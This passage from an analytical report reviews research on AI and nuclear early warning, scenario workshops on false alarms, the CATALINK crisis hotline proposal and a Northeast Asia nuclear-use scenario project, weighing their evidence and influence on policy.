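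The primer's clearest recent example is Pathfinder, a program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command. Before Pathfinder, the data was in separate systems and operators could not see it all together. Now they can assess threats faster, but they also depend on one program for data from many sensors.

Mishra and Reiner note that planners have historically preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input and whose reasoning people can check. They expect this preference to change as modern machine learning spreads, and see a shift in official language. The 2018 US nuclear policy review did not mention AI, but by 2025 US Strategic Command was asking for data scientists to help bring AI into nuclear systems.

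### China since 2019

The newer evidence supports Kania's account of the direction of Chinese strategy more than her expectations about AI. In 2019 she cited an estimate that better early warning would take China at least ten years. Citing largely Pentagon reporting, Su and colleagues write that China is now fielding a network of satellites and long-range radars, some designed to detect stealth aircraft. American officials believe China may be moving toward launch on warning, and point to its many new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force colonel, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

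However, Su and colleagues write that AI "has not yet been directly associated" with these efforts. So six years after Kania's report, there was still no public proof that China used AI in nuclear warning. Saalman, whose essay Kania used, co-wrote the SIPRI report, so the two works' accounts of Chinese fears are not fully independent.

There is better evidence for AI in satellite surveillance. In May 2024 a Chinese radar satellite captured images of the US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia. Su and colleagues say the satellite is believed to carry AI processors that identify targets quickly. That fits Kania's forecast about satellite images, but capturing images of a naval base is ordinary military intelligence work. Some Chinese experts are uneasy about AI. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in internet governance, wrote in 2025 that leaders might doubt an opaque nuclear control system in an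 emergency.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and it does not cover the information used to make that decision. A president could comply with it and still launch missiles because of an alert that had a 9 percent chance of being real.

American policy is broader on paper because it promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The United States tried to put similar words into a 2023 declaration on military AI but removed them when it sought other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected because they feared that a rule about human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

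Sethi proposes a more concrete safeguard, an air gap between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. With no network connection between them, a software error or a hacker could not pass directly from the warning system to the weapons. A leader who believed a false warning could still order a launch. Sethi concedes that no country could verify another's promises on such matters, but argues that each would gain from making its own command system safer.

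Governments had made little further progress by September 2026, when Kimball wrote that they still had no agreed definitions or way to hold each other to account. He urged Xi and President Donald Trump to open talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems at a summit planned for that month.

### Who used the 2019 papers

Later researchers have read the institute's work. The clearest case is the 2023 IST study, which the US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored. Wehsener and colleagues cite the overview of the Stanford workshop and about a dozen papers from 2019, and their pages on China draw mainly on Kania and Fiona Cunningham.

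They did not always use these papers carefully. They credit Cunningham with a passage about China's openness to new technology that appears almost word for word in Kania's report. They also write that the Chinese military "will likely continue to develop and deploy" nuclear command systems meant to integrate advances in AI, though Kania had found no clear proof that it had started. They offer little newer evidence about Chinese nuclear command, so they seem to have changed Kania's cautious "might" to "likely" mostly because the claim had been repeated.

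In its 2025 primer, IST thanks Hayes for his "expert insights" but cites no Nautilus paper. Su and colleagues cite the 2023 study, and cite a 2021 article by Hayes to support their concern that AI could increase both false positives and false negatives. Philip Reiner co-founded the organization that co-published Kania's report with Nautilus, and he is an author of both the 2023 study and the 2025 primer. Citations in IST's reports are therefore weaker evidence of wide interest than citations in SIPRI's.

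Influence on policy is much harder to find. The State Department sponsored the 2023 study and the German foreign ministry funded the SIPRI report, so officials in both countries had reason to read research that drew on the institute's work. Neither report identifies a decision that changed because of that work. The best-known policy in this field, human control over nuclear use, cannot have come from the 2023 study, because the United States, Britain and France had already endorsed it in a joint paper in July 2022. The Stanford papers are older and could have contributed, but so could many other works, and the public record does not connect the papers to the Biden–Xi statement.

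## Scenario workshops on false information, crisis hotlines and nuclear use in Northeast Asia

Real nuclear crises are too few and too secret to show all the ways a war might start, so Nautilus and its partners also wrote fictional ones. In a scenario workshop, small groups of specialists write a plausible story leading from present conditions to a disaster. They then look for points where someone could have prevented it.

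A story of this kind describes something that could happen, but not how likely it is. If it needs ten events in a row, each with an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, it has about one chance in 1,000 of coming true, even though each added detail may make it more convincing. The method is still useful, because preventing any one of the ten events stops that story, and some of them may be easy to prevent.

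### False alarms on social media

Nautilus's work on social media began with an essay, *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), which listed four false alarms from a period when the United States and North Korea were threatening each other with nuclear war. In August 2017 residents of Guam received an accidental "civil danger warning". In September American military families in South Korea got fake orders to evacuate. In January 2018 people in Hawaii received phone alerts about an incoming ballistic missile, and a few days later Japan's public broadcaster sent out a mistaken alert about a North Korean missile. Organizers of the later workshop counted six incidents, adding two from November and December 2017 that looked like signs of an American attack on North Korea.

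Hayes thought the fake evacuation order was the most dangerous of his four cases, because North Korean analysts probably treat the departure of American families as a sign that an attack is coming. The United States could quickly check a similar rumor against its satellites and radars. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so its first warning of an attack might come from Twitter. Its officials might also take jokes seriously. When Elon Musk joked that a rocket's trail was a "nuclear alien UFO from North Korea", Hayes suspected they would assume Musk spoke for President Trump, since everyone important in North Korean rocketry works for Kim Jong Un.

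Denials might not help, because an analyst in Pyongyang who saw thousands of accounts suddenly insist that no attack was under way might wonder who had organized them. Hayes therefore proposed an independent global warning center, set up before any crisis, that all nuclear-armed states could use to check their own systems. It could combine data from seismic stations and small satellites with live video from people near launch sites. Live video might work in Montana, but nobody could safely film a missile base in North Korea, and volunteers cannot watch submarines.

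The workshop took place that October at the Hewlett Foundation in California. Its full report, Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), gives the date as October 10, but the Nautilus Institute's web page for the report lists October 20. October 10 is more likely because it was a Wednesday, while October 20 was a Saturday.

Participants assumed that no commander would launch nuclear weapons because of social media posts alone, but they worried that a post might change an uncertain assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack". American warning staff handled 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week, and US Strategic Command now displays Twitter feeds next to missile tracks. Staff could mistake a post that repeats a false alarm for the independent confirmation they are waiting for. However,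 the organizers gave no evidence that any of the six incidents had affected a nuclear warning system, and American forces in Korea quickly corrected the fake evacuation order.

Four groups each took a crisis set in 2021 and added background noise, unexpected shocks and hard choices for leaders. Each group then had to invent a "circuit breaker", a way to interrupt the flow of false information before it led to war.

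In the story about Russia and NATO, a financial crash distracts Western governments and Russian troops move into Belarus. The Islamic State spreads rumors online that Russia is about to invade the Baltic states and that the Americans are about to attack Russian forces in Kaliningrad. Both sides raise their alert levels. The Islamic State then secretly explodes a small nuclear device in Syria, and everyone blames someone else. Unverified posts from Russia and Eastern Europe report missiles on their way to American cities, and the US warning system shows them too. Vladimir Putin has not answered the hotline during the crisis, and the American president, whom the group imagined as the lawyer Michael Avenatti, reaches for his phone to tweet.

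The group's circuit breaker closely resembled Hayes's warning center. A new international organization would run its own sensors and could use an app to ask millions of people whether they had seen a launch. If a seismic signal coincided with three reports of a trail in the sky, its staff would investigate. They would then send the same findings to the leaders of all the nuclear powers. The group thought that giving the organization no other job would make it harder to corrupt.

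This would be most useful against an unsupported rumor. It is less convincing in the story, where the president's own sensors also show missiles. He would have to trust foreigners over his own officers within minutes, and the people who flooded social media with fake reports could do the same to the app. Participants cited ShakeAlert, an earthquake warning system that works within seconds, as evidence that the public can receive fast warnings it trusts. But nobody is trying to fake an earthquake, and a false earthquake alarm does little harm because people respond only by taking cover.

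People who had worked on harmful content told the workshop that slowing users down was one of the best defenses, and that a human had to check doubtful posts because their meaning depends on context. Participants expected even human checking to fail once deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) became common, since checkers might not be able to tell what was real. Checking would probably also take too long for a nuclear decision.

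AI plays a larger role in the workshop's Taiwan scenario. American analysts use it successfully to track China's mobile missile launchers, while bombers wait within range. Chinese commanders realize that the United States might now be able to destroy their missiles, so they press to strike first. Better software could therefore make war more likely even if it makes no mistakes.

### CATALINK, a hotline for nine leaders

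All four groups relied on conversations between people the leaders trusted, and in the Russian story the hotline did not help. On October 21 and 22, 2019, Nautilus and Technology for Global Security held another workshop at Stanford, with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, to design a better hotline. They started from an idea that Eric Grosse, a former vice president for security engineering at Google, had presented at the January 2019 workshop.

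Each existing hotline connects only two governments, and some pairs of nuclear-armed states have none. Hotlines may also fail when leaders need them most. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), the workshop's report, cites Ashton Carter's 1987 warning that the Washington-Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if each side spared the other's capital. Bracken added that armed forces expect to attack enemy communications but ignore in their planning how the enemy might respond.

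The workshop proposed CATALINK, whose name combines "cataclysm" and "link". Each leader would have a Puck, a small, tough computer that only encrypts, sends and receives short messages, mostly text. Its designers wanted as few parts and as little code as possible, so that experts could inspect all of it. They chose seL4, a core operating system whose code has been mathematically proven to do what its specification requires. The hardware design would be public too, so that each country could make the device in a factory it trusted.

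Two leaders need the same secret key to read each other's messages, and their governments must exchange it in person before any crisis. This avoids the public-key encryption that quantum computers threaten most. But there are 36 possible pairs among nine leaders, and any pair that had never exchanged keys could not read each other's messages.

The messages would travel over ROCCS, the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System. It is a mesh network, in which every node can relay messages, so they can take another route if some nodes are destroyed. Nodes might use satellites, fiber-optic cables or several kinds of radio, and the designers particularly favored putting them on ships. The network would carry encrypted traffic all the time, which would show that it still worked and prevent eavesdroppers from knowing when leaders had started talking.

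CATALINK's designers estimated that it would take about ten minutes to start a Puck, write a message, send it and have someone read it at the other end, if the recipient was ready. A question and its answer would take about twenty. If an American president learned of a Russian launch ten minutes after it happened and asked Moscow about it, the reply would arrive at about the same time as the missiles. Leaders could save time by using messages translated in advance, such as "I intend to stand down". Even so, CATALINK looks more useful for calming a crisis before any alarm, or for ending a war after the first explosions, than for checking whether an alarm is real.

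The workshop tested the idea against a story called "A Bad Model", which was its closest look at AI in early warning. In the story, a NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian batteries in Kaliningrad. Russia puts its forces on alert, and an American warning system built on several layers of AI reports an unprecedented probability of a counterattack, but its engineers cannot explain why. A private company then suggests that Russian hackers may have corrupted the data used to train the system.

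A hotline would let the American president ask what Russia was doing, but Moscow would deny an attack whether or not one was coming. Participants suggested that leaders might send evidence, such as an image of a radar track or data from a flight recorder. Such evidence could help NATO show that its missile launch was an accident. Russia would find it harder to prove that it was not about to attack, and a government whose hackers had corrupted the warning system would have to admit the hack to explain the false alarm.

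Participants doubted that governments would trust a device designed abroad, which is why each country would build its own. This does not fully solve the problem, because the countries would still share the network. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* page, states would own ROCCS jointly and agree in advance on how to maintain it. A rival could still switch off its part of the network, although encryption would keep it from reading messages.

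Whether leaders would use the Puck was a harder question. In another workshop scenario, American and Chinese leaders both want to negotiate after a naval clash, but neither calls first for fear of looking weak. A leader who has never used the Puck may not turn to it in an emergency, but frequent use would make it less special. Participants concluded that the technology mattered less than the relationships and habits around it. This is a serious concession in a proposal for a new device, although a reliable line would remove one reason not to call.

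The original plan called for a Puck prototype within a year, for $10–12 million, and a working network with nine to fourteen states within two years. That has not happened. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), formerly Technology for Global Security, runs the project and says it convened the 2019 meetings where the idea arose, without mentioning Nautilus. IST announced Swiss and German support through 2027 in May 2025 and held a CATALINK workshop in Geneva in February 2026.

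*The CATALINK Brief*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in April 2026, says that the prototype code is public and the team is still looking for state supporters. It names no nuclear-armed state that has agreed to use the system. IST and the European Leadership Network have called the project ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, which is still far from deployment. In November 2026, IST's Catherine Murphy asked in *Lost Signals* whether leaders could still trust the hotlines that governments built after the Cuban missile crisis.

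### Nuclear use in Northeast Asia

From 2021 to 2024, Nautilus ran a larger scenario project with APLN and Nagasaki University's Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition (RECNA). The project spent one year on how nuclear weapons might be used in the region, another on the effects of their use, and a third on prevention. The international relations scholar Van Jackson (2024) synthesized the results in *What Should Be Done?*.

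The team wrote 30 "use cases", each following a conflict from its trigger through the first nuclear explosion to possible outcomes, which ranged from a peace deal to global nuclear war. Leaders started a nuclear war deliberately in some cases and misread their enemy in others. The team modeled the effects of five of the cases.

| Case | Who uses nuclear weapons | Explosions | Yield of each (kilotons) |
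|---|---|---|---|
| We're Still Here | North Korea, then the United States | 3 | 8 or 10 |
| US Leadership Hubris | United States, then North Korea and China | 18 | 8 to 300 |
| Use by Terrorists | A terrorist group | 1 | 10 |
| Conflict from Ukraine Spreads East | Russia, then the United States | 8 | 8, 150 or 200 |
| Not Going Well in Taiwan | China, then the United States | 24 | 8 to 300 |

In "US Leadership Hubris", an erratic American president believes North Korea's nuclear arsenal is vulnerable. He orders a nuclear attack on the Yongbyon nuclear complex and on missile sites, convinced this will deter North Korea from using nuclear weapons later. Nobody has the authority to stop him. North Korea fires back, China joins in, and 18 weapons explode. The command system carries out a valid order, so it fails only if its purpose includes protecting the world from a president's bad judgment.

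The casualty estimates come from computer simulations of the five cases. Jackson reports that even explosions in thinly populated areas would probably kill thousands of people. Attacks aimed at military targets could kill many hundreds of thousands within days or months, and radiation could cause hundreds of thousands of further deaths from cancer. Fallout could also cross borders and add to political tension even where the doses were low.

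Fire is one reason for such a wide range. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 300-kiloton weapon flattens about eleven times the area that an 8-kiloton one does. Heat reaches farther than blast, and in clear air the area it can set alight grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so the larger weapon can ignite nearly forty times the area. Jackson warns that the resulting mass fires can kill more people than the other direct effects, and that military planners have paid too little attention to them. But such fires only sometimes form, so any estimate of deaths depends on assumptions about weather, buildings and the choice of targets.

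Jackson divides the danger into structural and situational risk. Structural risk comes from the military balance, for example when a country fears losing its weapons unless it fires them first. Situational risk grows when rivals communicate through threats, exercises and missile tests, which are easy to misread. Both risks were high between the United States and North Korea in 2017.

The final report offers 23 recommendations, in three groups:

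- "Warming" actions are gestures that cost nothing militarily, such as an American declaration that the Korean War is over and a pledge by all sides not to assassinate leaders.
- "Ripening" actions are steps that a country can take alone. The US Congress could forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless it has authorized war, and it could stop funding a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy.
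- "Reciprocal transformations" need negotiation. They include advance notice of missile launches and a ban on low-yield "tactical" nuclear weapons.

The proposed limit on the president is the clearest answer to "US Leadership Hubris". It would also give officers a much stronger legal basis for refusing an order. Members of Congress introduced bills to impose such a limit in 2016 and 2021, but only a minority supported them.

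Jackson offers another, weaker answer to the same case, which is to take the nuclear warheads off America's land-based intercontinental missiles, partly to remove a president's temptation to use them, and put conventional warheads on the remaining missiles. But the president could still order a nuclear attack from a submarine. Jackson also objects to the Navy's cruise missile because an enemy could not tell whether it carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Converted intercontinental missiles would have the same problem unless rivals could verify that none of them was nuclear.

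Jackson also treats the scenarios as stronger evidence than they are. He acknowledges that experts can't put reliable probabilities on nuclear war, but he writes that the scenarios repeatedly affirmed that actions taken for deterrence are a major source of risk. The team wrote those scenarios, so if many of them start with a misread threat, that is much better evidence of what the team worries about than of what causes wars. In the Taiwan scenario, by contrast, China uses nuclear weapons to force an end to the fighting, and a better hotline might not dissuade it.

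Jackson concedes that some of his proposals may seem far-fetched, and argues that governments should adopt them together because each makes the others easier. That is plausible, but it makes the package hard to test, since anyone can blame one measure's failure on the absence of the others.

AI plays no part in the descriptions of the five modeled cases, and none of the 23 recommendations is about it. Problems with command systems play a much larger part. In one path to nuclear war, conventional attacks destroy the command systems of China or North Korea, which then fires its nuclear weapons while it still can. The project's early lessons include protecting power and communications from the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and giving commanders clear orders about what to do if they lose contact with their leaders.

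The recommendation closest to the debate about AI is a ban on "dead hand" systems, which Jackson defines as ones that launch missiles automatically when radar detects an attack. He proposes it for the United States, China and North Korea, because a technical fault could start a war. He cites the Taiwan war scenario in support, but notes that China has no such system in it. He leaves out Russia, and with it the Perimeter system, because the war in Ukraine made recommendations involving Russia too complicated.
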